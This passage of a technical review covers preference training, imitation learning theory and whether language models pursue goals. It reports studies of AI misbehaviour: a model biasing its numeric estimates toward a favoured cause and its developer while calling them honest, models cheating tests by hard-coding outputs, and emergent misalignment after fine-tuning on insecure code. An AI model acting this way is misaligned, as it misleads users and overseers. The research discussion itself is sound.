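| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Direct: human pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Direct: human pairs, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
| Two-stage, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Two-stage, starting from the direct model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Two-stage training from the SFT model took as many gradient steps as one pass of direct training, so its lead of about six points doesn't come from longer training.

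The second stage differs from the theorem in one respect. If the reward model gives one summary a 70% chance of beating another, human labels would favour it seven times in ten, but the reward model's ranking favours it every time. The two-stage method therefore pushes harder towards high rewards than the theorem allows, which may help it in a test that counts wins. Swamy and colleagues partly answer this objection by also measuring the quantity that both methods are supposed to optimise, which combines the likelihood of the human choices with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A round of two-stage training improved the direct model on this measure too.

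They then tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rates only from 56.1% to 56.6% and from 60.8% to 61.2%, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples help by making the optimisation easier, even though they add no information. A round of two-stage training still raised the direct model from 56.8% to 65.2% when all the training pairs came from the SFT model, with GPT-4o as the labeller. This suggests that the gap doesn't depend on reward models making better use of varied data. Poor control of the distance from the reference model can't be the whole explanation either, since every run used the same penalty, and earlier work had found that adding a KL penalty to DPO didn't close the gap.

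A separate reward model did predict human preferences better, although it started from the same network and learned from the same pairs. On held-out human comparisons, the smaller reward model reached a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.567 when the language model's own log-probability was used as the reward and 0.526 when DPO's ratio was used.

### Is checking easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the separate reward model has a simpler task to learn. Checking that 8,633 is 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors requires a search. A learner that sees correct and incorrect factorisations might learn the rule "multiply and compare" from a few examples, long before it could find factors itself.

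The theorem treats every function in the class alike, but neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. If a simple reward explains people's choices, the reward model will probably learn it, and the second stage is then limited to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that the result is the maximum likelihood policy within this smaller set, provided the second stage is exact. So two-stage training is still likelihood maximisation, with the added assumption that people's standards are simpler than the behaviour that meets them. That assumption can lead to a better model even though two-stage training creates no information about preferences.

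Direct training can't rely on the same assumption, because a policy's log-probabilities correspond to Q-values, which score a token together with everything that can follow it. In a maze, a few successful routes are enough to show where the goal is, but a policy or Q-function has to capture the best direction at every junction.

To test the explanation, Swamy and colleagues looked for tasks on which checking should be about as hard as writing, and predicted that the gap would disappear. With summaries of only two words, direct training reached 21.9% and a further round of two-stage training raised this to 23.2%, a far smaller gain than before. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a hidden human summary. A perfect checker would have to know the hidden summaries, and anyone who knew them could copy them out. From a starting score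 of 0.354, two-stage training led to 0.352 and a second pass of direct training led to 0.358.

Both predictions came true, which is good evidence, but each result has another possible explanation. A two-word summary leaves little room for improvement. If a reward model can't predict the hidden summaries, its rankings will be poor and training on them won't help, however hard the summaries are to write. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best of a larger model's summaries nearly as well as one with 6.9 billion. This is stronger evidence, because it suggests that judging summaries doesn't need a large network.

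The gap should also depend on the amount of data and vanish with unlimited comparisons, because direct training could then learn the right behaviour everywhere. In an experiment that used different fractions of the data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues reply that summarisation probably needs far more data than the dataset contains. They may be right, but then the experiment couldn't have produced evidence against their explanation.

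Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can judge answers correctly without being able to write them. This seems to contradict the account of Swamy and colleagues, who hold that fitting a policy's log-probabilities to preferences is as hard as learning to write answers.

The two results are about different things. The proof by Razin and colleagues shows that a policy with this property exists, but not how many comparisons a learner needs to find it. Suppose a question has one right answer and a trillion wrong ones, and the policy makes the right answer a million times as probable as each wrong one. The policy ranks the right answer above every wrong one, yet gives it only about once in a million attempts. A low loss on preference pairs therefore doesn't guarantee good writing, which is a reason to expect a second stage of training to help.

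Researchers disagree about why implicit rewards make worse judges. Swamy and colleagues blame the difficulty of learning to write, while Razin and colleagues blame a dependence on particular tokens. The test with Hamiltonian cycles favours Razin and colleagues, because the implicit reward model couldn't write any cycles but still judged them slightly better than the explicit model did. But two-stage training needs only a better judge, whatever makes it better. Razin and colleagues also found that explicit reward models separate good answers from bad ones by a wider margin, relative to the spread of their scores. Earlier work had linked wider margins of this kind to faster reinforcement learning.

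### Errors that build up

Preference training starts with a model that can already write. An older worry about SFT and pretraining is that one mistake makes others more likely once the model has to continue its own text. The classical bound on the resulting loss, from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), grows with the square of the task's length.

The bound is easy to derive. Let the learner make a mistake with probability at most ε at each step, as long as it is still on the expert's path. In the worst case, a mistake at step t takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs T − t + 1 mistakes. Adding up over all steps gives

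ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

With 500 steps and ε = 0.001, this is about 125 mistakes. If the learner recovered after each mistake, it would make Tε, or half a mistake on average.

Li and colleagues claim that training on the endogenous reward makes this growth linear, but comparing their two upper bounds doesn't prove it, as the previous section explained. It's also doubtful that the growth is quadratic under plain likelihood training.

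Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behavior cloning can avoid compounding errors. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The model and the expert follow the same path until the model first departs from it, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether we measure it along the expert's path or the model's. If R is the largest total reward available, the model's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most R times this chance.

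The old analysis bounded the chance of disagreement by adding up an error for every step, which brought in an extra factor of T. Maximum likelihood fits the probability of whole sequences, so Foster and colleagues can bound the disagreement over a whole sequence at once. With n demonstrations and a choice of N policies, the model's shortfall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R log(2N/δ)/n.

The length appears only through R. If each step is worth up to one point, R equals the length, and the loss grows linearly. Doubling the length then requires about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many under the old bound.

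This result has three conditions. The set of policies must contain the expert's own policy. The model must share parameters across positions, as language models do, so that longer sequences don't mean more to learn. The expert must be deterministic, which human writers are not. Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert is not deterministic, doubling the length can again require four times the data. Only twice the data is needed if no single action can change the expected total reward by much.

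In general, no learner can avoid these limits, even if an expert corrects it as it goes. A reward computed from the same demonstrations could do better only with further assumptions, such as Li and colleagues' assumption that the writers are noisily optimal for one reward.

When Foster and colleagues kept the total reward on the same scale, the loss did not increase significantly over longer runs of a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, as predicted. The loss did grow on a text task in which the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, where longer series require a more complex policy. The theorem allows this, because the loss can grow when the set of policies has to grow. But a long essay or proof is probably more like the bracket task than the robot's steady walk.

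### When no available model is right

The condition that the model can represent the expert exactly is the hardest to accept for language. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that without it, next-token prediction can fail to learn anything useful, even when a good model is available and the optimisation is perfect.

Suppose we have to choose between two models. The first gives the correct probability to 99% of what people write, but gives each remaining text a probability e¹⁰⁰⁰ times too small. The second gives every text that people write a probability e⁵ times too small, so 99.3% of what it produces is text that nobody would write. Relative to a perfect model, the average loss in log-probability is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the first model and 5 for the second. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the second model, whereas a reward for acceptable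 text would favour the first.

According to the same paper, a learner can in principle avoid this kind of error growth, and changing the training objective can help. But there is a fundamental limit to how much any computationally efficient method can improve on next-token prediction.

One way to change the objective is to train on the model's own continuations. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) propose energy-based fine-tuning. The method samples several continuations from points inside a training text and turns each continuation into a list of numerical features. It then uses a policy gradient to move the statistics of these features towards those of the real continuations. The reward comes from the demonstrations, so the method needs neither a checker nor human comparisons.

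On coding and translation, it was as accurate as reinforcement learning with a checker and more accurate than SFT. It also predicted held-out text better than either, as measured by cross-entropy (the average of −log p), so in these experiments better answers didn't require lower likelihood. The improvement over SFT in cross-entropy is surprising because SFT minimises cross-entropy on its training data. It suggests that the SFT models hadn't found the best available predictor of new text, either because they had too little data or because the optimisation stopped at a worse solution.

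### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The two methods also differ in how they affect the model's other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used either SFT or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which they ran with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed after GRPO but fell after SFT, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

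To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to train to completion. A network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so 2, 4 and 8 are all correct answers for a 6. Many policies can answer correctly every time. SFT trains the network to copy whichever labels are in the dataset, while reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer.

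They found that forgetting depended on how much training had changed the model's answers on the new task, and hardly at all on the training method. A curve based on the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the digit task and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the network's weights explained 34% to 58% on the digit task, depending on the measure.

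Reinforcement learning changes the model less than SFT does because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose the original model gives A 40% of the time and B 10%, both correct, and wrong answers the other 50%. Keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, gives A 80% and B 20%. Of all the policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the trained model to the original, log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the SFT data contains only B, SFT can also produce a policy that is always correct, but the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.30.

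Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect policy, under conditions that neural networks don't strictly satisfy. The proof measures closeness by the divergence from the trained model to the original, but the best predictor of forgetting is the divergence from the original to the trained model. In the example, this second divergence is infinite for any perfect policy, because a perfect policy gives wrong answers zero probability. The mismatch probably matters little for real models, whose probabilities never quite reach zero. The divergence used in the proof also explained 93% of the variation in forgetting on the digit task.

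Two further experiments show that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labels for the digit task would change the model least, and SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's performance. On the science questions, a method that learns only from the model's own correct answers, which amounts to SFT on filtered samples, behaved like GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad answers written by others behaved like SFT, so learning from mistakes isn't what protects old abilities.

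This is compatible with the argument by Swamy and colleagues that a model's own samples have no special value, because they were asking whether such samples contain new information about what people prefer. Shenfeld and colleagues ask which of many equally good policies training will reach, and the starting point affects the answer.

They don't know why a larger change on the new task damages old abilities, and they haven't tested the largest models. But the digit task shows a problem for anyone who wants to recover a reward, because two models can earn the same perfect reward while their log-probabilities, and therefore their endogenous rewards, are quite different.

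### A checker changes the target

Sometimes the two methods give different models because they have different objectives. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies this with a task that is very hard for networks to learn directly. The input is a list of values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. The training text mixes short examples, which give only the answer, with long ones that work it out step by step. After pretraining, the model is trained with reinforcement learning, which in one version rewards only a correct final answer.

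Suppose 10% of the examples are long, and the model has learned to get the answer right whenever it writes out the steps but only guesses when it doesn't. Maximum likelihood reproduces the mixture, so the model is right 55% of the time, and more text of the same kind won't change that. Now let the model train repeatedly on its own correct answers. All the long answers survive the filter but only half of the short ones, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer:

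| Round | Long answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 55% |
| 2 | 31% | 65% |
| 4 | 64% | 82% |
| 6 | 88% | 94% |

Pretraining had already taught the model the method, but it rarely used it. Reinforcement learning made the method common by using the checker's information about which answers were right. No equivalence theorem rules this out, because the reward doesn't come from the text. Training on a reward recovered from the text would reproduce the 10%, or, if it optimised that reward harder, might favour the short answers because they are more common.

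### Which assumptions fail?

The equivalence requires exact optimisation, an entropy bonus of matching weight, and a model class that contains the right answer. None of these conditions holds for real language models. Although the theorem for preferences doesn't require unlimited data, scarce data makes these failures matter, because a network with too few examples ends up with whichever functions it learns most easily.

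Of these, limited data and a preference for simple functions together best explain why a separate reward model helps. A limited model class is the most likely reason errors build up over long texts, since Foster and colleagues control those errors without a reward when the class is adequate. Both problems should shrink as models and datasets grow, though nobody has shown how fast.

Training in practice doesn't optimise exactly, and this often hurts reinforcement learning more than SFT. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 artificial problems about diagnosing failed training runs, with a program to grade the answers. In a pilot, SFT on 1,200 worked examples reached a score of 0.785 on the hard problems, while fifteen steps of GRPO from the base model raised the score only from 0.311 to 0.314. In the main experiment,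 60 steps of GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points out of 100 on familiar problems, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones.

They suggest that the model had little left to learn from, because it made most of its remaining mistakes in every sample. GRPO has no gradient when all the answers to a prompt get the same score. A demonstration can correct such a mistake, but reinforcement learning can do so only once the model happens to avoid it. The result shows that a better optimum doesn't help if training can't reach it. But the runs were short and the problems artificial, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds little elsewhere.

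The entropy weight is different because developers choose it. For example, a policy might make one right answer a million times as probable as each of a trillion wrong ones. If the reward is this policy's log-probability, optimising it with an entropy bonus of weight 1 returns the same policy, which is right about once in a million attempts. With a weight of 0.5, the optimal policy is right half the time, and with 0.25 it is almost always right. The reward and its ranking of the answers are the same in all three cases.

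In practice, developers rarely set the KL penalty to the weight that would make the two methods equivalent. The experiments on endogenous rewards, for example, used far weaker penalties. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also shows that when a checker scores the answers, ordinary reinforcement learning gives hard prompts less weight than maximum likelihood training would. Larger models and more data won't remove these differences, because they come from the training objectives.

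## Does a model trained by imitation pursue the reward that its training implies?

Every derivation so far treats the trained model as the optimal policy for some reward, but this doesn't imply that the model is trying to get that reward. Calling a policy optimal only describes its behaviour. To pursue the reward, the model would have to represent it as a goal and act on that goal, and showing this takes much more evidence.

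### A description that always fits

With a matching entropy bonus, any model that gives every answer some probability is optimal for a reward equal to its own log-probabilities. This holds for an untrained network as well as a careful assistant, so it can't show that either has a goal. The reward also can't help us predict how the model will answer a new prompt, because calculating the reward for an answer requires the probability that the model will give it.

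Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define a system's "behavioral objective" as what perfect IRL would recover from its behaviour. They note that even a bottle cap arguably has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This depends on the system's internal workings, so its behaviour alone can't show whether it is an optimiser.

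### What would count as pursuit?

Behaviour in a new situation can still be informative. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically until they enter a maze with blue doors and red objects elsewhere. An agent that had memorised common routes would also look the same in training, but in the new maze it would make its usual turns and fail.

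When a language model appears to pursue a goal, the main alternative explanation is that it is imitating people who do. People write in pursuit of goals, so a model that continues a negotiator's emails will bargain. Evidence that the model itself has a goal has to come from cases where pursuing that goal would produce different behaviour from imitating typical text.

Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network. If they find a representation of how good an outcome is, alter it, and see the model's choices change to match, then the model is using that representation to choose. Logits alone don't provide this evidence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats them as utilities and sets out the conditions under which they would count as stable preferences. One condition is that a model offered the same option as both A and B should give each letter half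 the probability, since giving A 70% would show a preference for the letter.

### Reward as a shaping force

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that even reinforcement learning needn't produce a model that seeks reward. In policy gradient methods, reward is a number in an update rule, and it strengthens some of the network's computations. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is processing rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen the computations that lead to tidying. Even if the robot later discovers what the button does, its training hasn't strengthened a tendency to press it.

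Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one of them. This definition doesn't require an internal search, unlike Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded object is the only red one, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume exploration so thorough that no agent in the real world could survive it.

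Critics also point to models that cheat on their tests, for example by hard-coding the outputs a program should compute. Such cheating shows that training reinforced a shortcut, but not that the model cares about the score. A better objection is that a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the robot learns about it only after its habits have formed. The language model may therefore already reason about how to get reward, and training could strengthen that reasoning. Turner acknowledges that his essay doesn't analyse pretrained models.

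Turner draws a similar lesson for loss signals, where the argument is stronger. Suppose half of all texts begin with A, after which the next token is one of two equally likely options, and half begin with B, after which the next token is certain. A model that pursued low loss might favour B to make the second token easier to predict. But raising the probability of B to 90% would increase its average loss on the first token from 0.69 to 1.20. Its average loss on the second token would stay at 0.35, because during training the first token comes from the dataset whatever the model predicts. Likelihood training therefore penalises a model for shifting its predictions to make later tokens easier to predict.

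Reinforcement learning on the recovered reward could encourage a model to pursue that reward. If the model wrote its own texts and received their log-probability under the data as reward, a text that began with B would receive −0.69 and one that began with A would receive −1.39. Without an entropy bonus, the model would learn to start with B every time.

### A predictor and its characters

The point about steering is central to the simulator view of language models. On this view, the network is like the laws of physics, which govern a rocket's flight but have no destination. It can write a tyrant's speech and then the reply of a rebel who wants to overthrow the tyrant, without favouring either side. Any goals belong to the characters, and the characters disappear when the scene changes. Better prediction doesn't make the characters better at achieving their goals, because predicting a bad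 planner accurately means writing bad plans.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to chat assistants. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, talking to a chatbot is much like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing.

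Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects that predicting a writer can take more ability than the writer had. For example, a web page might list the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Its writer only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factorise it. If the first prime is equally likely to be any of 1,000, a model that can't factorise and gets no usable clue from the product has an average loss of at least log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 on that prime. A model that can factorise has almost none. Similarly, an actress who plays an error-prone character has to know which errors the character would make, but needn't be prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a system trained to predict text thought the way people do.

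One commenter accuses the post of defending a claim about the training task and then asserting a different one about the trained system. The task is prediction, but what kind of network results from training on it is an empirical question. Others dispute the statement that the task is harder than being a human, since being human has no obvious maximum score. Defenders of the statement, and Yudkowsky, take it to mean that the training objective still favours improvement after a model reaches human ability.

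On that reading the argument is sound, but it concerns the predictor's ability and doesn't show which goals, if any, the predictor has. It still makes the simulator view less reassuring, because a network more capable than its characters must contain machinery that doesn't belong to any of them, and we don't know what that machinery does.

### Why training might produce a goal

Hubinger and colleagues give reasons why the machinery might include a search with an objective of its own. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits and the task consists of N situations that each need a different policy. Tuning the responses directly gives each situation P/N bits. Alternatively, training can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that supplies x bits in whatever situation it meets, for a total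 of

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits per situation. Let P be 1,000, and let a procedure that supplies 10 bits cost 600. With 10 situations, direct tuning wins by 100 bits to 50. With 1,000 situations, search wins by 10.4 to 1. Text is extremely varied, so if the toy model is right, language models are a plausible place for search to appear.

They also suggest that predicting people might require a process like human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another. A network that has such a process could reuse it for its own outputs. The resulting objective may fit the training data and still differ from the one the developers specified, as with the red doors.

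The argument has gaps, some of which Hubinger and colleagues identify themselves. Training by small steps may never find a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. Pressure to compute answers quickly favours ready-made rules of thumb over search. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. On the simulator view, a network might search for a chess player's best move only to predict the player, and then predict a blunder because this player often blunders. A search inside the network is evidence of the network's own goal only if it also shapes text in which no character has that goal.

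Even a pure predictor wouldn't automatically be safe. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think that language models can be understood as predictors of the world, and that people could use them safely by carefully choosing what to have them predict. But they warn that this approach has potentially fatal safety problems.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

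Most experiments on this question use chat models, which have usually had preference training or reinforcement learning after likelihood training, so a goal found in one need not come from imitation. Anthropic's *persona selection model* page leaves open whether this later training gives models goals beyond writing plausible text.

The best-known case for real preferences is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, with each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

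Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1%. If a model chose by tossing a coin for each pair, the chance would be 25%.

This fit could have failed, unlike that of the log-probability reward, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and the choices between them need not match any single ranking. The rankings also included preferences that no developer would have intended. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

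These results are evidence of a stable ranking, but they don't show whether it belongs to the network or to a character the network has learned to play, since a character can also have consistent opinions. Larger models had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because their pretraining data overlaps. That explanation would be consistent with the ranking belonging to a character learned from text.

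In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the rankings are so coherent. They reason that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A set of seven passed if the model chose each version at least as often as any less desirable one.

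| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole series. However, a model that ignored the improvements would pass. The results are evidence against models having a single fixed goal that becomes clearer with scale. They are compatible with a model having a character whose opinions are only roughly worked out, and the gains from reasoning suggest that models partly construct their preferences while answering.

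Preferences can also change with the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard preference questions with their play in strategic games. The preferences estimated from the answers showed more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than those estimated from the play. If the same goal had guided both, the estimates would have been similar.

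### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested pursuit more directly. They first ranked outcomes by preference for each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, telling it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was judged the best. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third.

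Other language models compared the two pieces without seeing the prompts. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the pieces could have done better, because their work won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt added an explicit call for effort. They also didn't ignore consequences altogether. Work whose success would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated consequence. This looks more like an assistant's trained reluctance than the pursuit of a ranked list of outcomes.

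In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a case where values do change behaviour. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one example, with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate in steps from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly describing the answer as honest in its reasoning. Claude models also gave lower odds of an AI crash when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards their own developer.

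Differences between the two studies could explain their different results. In the giraffe task, the answer itself decides where the money goes, and a small change in one assumption is enough to shift the answer. In the writing tasks, a model would have to sustain better work for a distant prize. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test Claude models, which were more biased than the GPT models in the giraffe task. Still, Betley and colleagues report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so the null result from the writing tasks may not hold for every kind of task.

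The giraffe result is the best behavioural evidence here that a model has a goal, because the model adjusts its answer to bring about an outcome, even though the user explicitly asked for accuracy. But an assistant character who cares about good causes would do the same, and Betley and colleagues don't claim that the models pursue these values in all contexts. The result also doesn't support the idea that a model pursues its own log-probability.

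### A preference inside the network

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in the network itself. They recorded which of two tasks a model chose to complete, used these choices to fit utilities for thousands of tasks, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's internal activations. They call the direction defined by the probe's weights the preference vector. In Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, they added this vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the vector's sign. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

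This meets the standard that altering a representation should change the choice. But the preferences depended on which character the model was playing. With the default Assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 below harmless ones on average. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 higher. The same vector also controlled the choices of other characters, so the characters share some of the mechanism behind their preferences.

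Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of the common underlying preference that one might expect if a single hidden agent were playing all the characters. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the characters have working preferences more than the idea that the network has a goal of its own. It tested only choices between two tasks in a prompt, not the pursuit of a goal over many steps.

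### Narrow examples, broad changes

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples tests imitation more directly, because the change in the model's behaviour comes from likelihood training alone, even if it started as a chat model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiment that began this research, in which Betley and other researchers fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code. The models began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This didn't happen when the code was secure, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational.

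The educational version is the most informative because the stated reason for the code shouldn't have mattered much if training had given the models the goal of producing insecure code. The reason does matter if the examples serve as evidence about who is writing, since a teacher and a saboteur may write the same vulnerable program. Marks and colleagues' account explains the result this way, as a shift in the Assistant's character.

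*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found internal evidence for this account in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features linked to safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model produced harmful answers up to 62% of the time, and steering a misaligned model in the opposite direction returned it to nearly normal.

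Training on human-written documents with relevant content didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. A possible explanation is that a manipulative answer in the Assistant's place is much stronger evidence of what the Assistant is like than a document about a manipulator. Vetter and colleagues note that the phrasing of model-written text may also contribute.

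The new character isn't always a coherent one. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of harmful example. They took the most harmful of ten answers to each question, and asked each model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better:

| Training examples | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
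|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models in the lower three rows described themselves as aligned but gave harmful answers openly. A model with a secret harmful aim might also describe itself as aligned, but giving such answers would tend to reveal the aim. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were nearly at right angles, so training could shift one without the other. Training on bad advice about finance, medicine or sport produces something like a harmful character that describes itself as harmful. The other three datasets produce harmful habits without a matching self-description, which is evidence for neither a goal nor a complete character.

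*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that narrow fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. If so, some of the harmful answers would come from this damage rather than from any character's aims.

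## Could a reward recovered from data help to align or audit AI systems?

A recovered reward could be useful even if no model pursues it. Developers might train assistants on it instead of on human preference labels, and auditors might use it to check what a model's training rewarded. Auditing is easier than replacing labels because the recovered reward only has to match what the training rewarded, not what people want.

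### The case for doing without labels

Li and colleagues' main argument for the endogenous reward is that it costs less. Their method needs neither a separate reward model nor a preference dataset, which is slow and expensive to collect, especially for images and video. Developers can already save money by having a stronger language model compare the answers, but the trained model may then pick up the stronger model's stylistic habits.

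The endogenous reward ranks answers by how often people write them, which can be very different from what people think of those answers. A model that predicts all of this text has probably still learned a lot about what people consider good, because the text contains a wide range of human judgement, including reviews, corrections and arguments about manners.

### When the common answer is wrong

Suppose 80% of the relevant text repeats a misconception, 20% states the truth, and a model has learned these frequencies exactly. The misconception's reward then exceeds the truth's by log 4 ≈ 1.39. Optimising this reward with an entropy bonus of weight λ = 1 reproduces the 80/20 split. The misconception's share rises to about 94% at λ = 0.5 and 99.6% at λ = 0.25. More text of the same kind would not correct this, because the frequencies would stay the same.

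Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Somebody wins the lottery even though each win is improbable, and repeating a lie a million times doesn't make it true. Lopez-Paz would instead judge a statement by whether it holds up when the observer or the environment changes. That is a better test of truth, but somebody has to decide which changes are relevant.

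In practice, models often do better than the example suggests. According to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer the correct answer. This may be partly because there are many ways to be wrong. If the 80% were split evenly among eight different errors, the truth would have the highest reward at 20%. But in the paper's main experiments, when the false answers followed one coherent rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. Popular misconceptions are usually coherent in this way because people copy them from each other.

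### Three repairs

One reply is to curate the data. In the example, the filtered data favours the truth only if the filter keeps true statements more than four times as often as false ones. Whoever builds the filter must be able to tell them apart, and this judgement serves the same purpose as preference labels. Curation also has limits. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that training corpora inevitably contain errors and half-truths, and that the training objective would lead to errors even with error-free data.

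Another reply is to subtract the log-probability under a reference model, as Dense-Path REINFORCE does. Suppose the reference model gives the misconception a probability of 80% and the truth 20%, and fine-tuning changes these to 70% and 30%. The truth then gets a reward of log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41 and the misconception gets −0.13, so the truth correctly ranks higher. If fine-tuning had instead raised the misconception to 90%, the truth would get −0.69 and the misconception 0.12. This method gives higher rewards to answers that fine-tuning made more likely, so the ranking depends on the fine-tuning data people choose.

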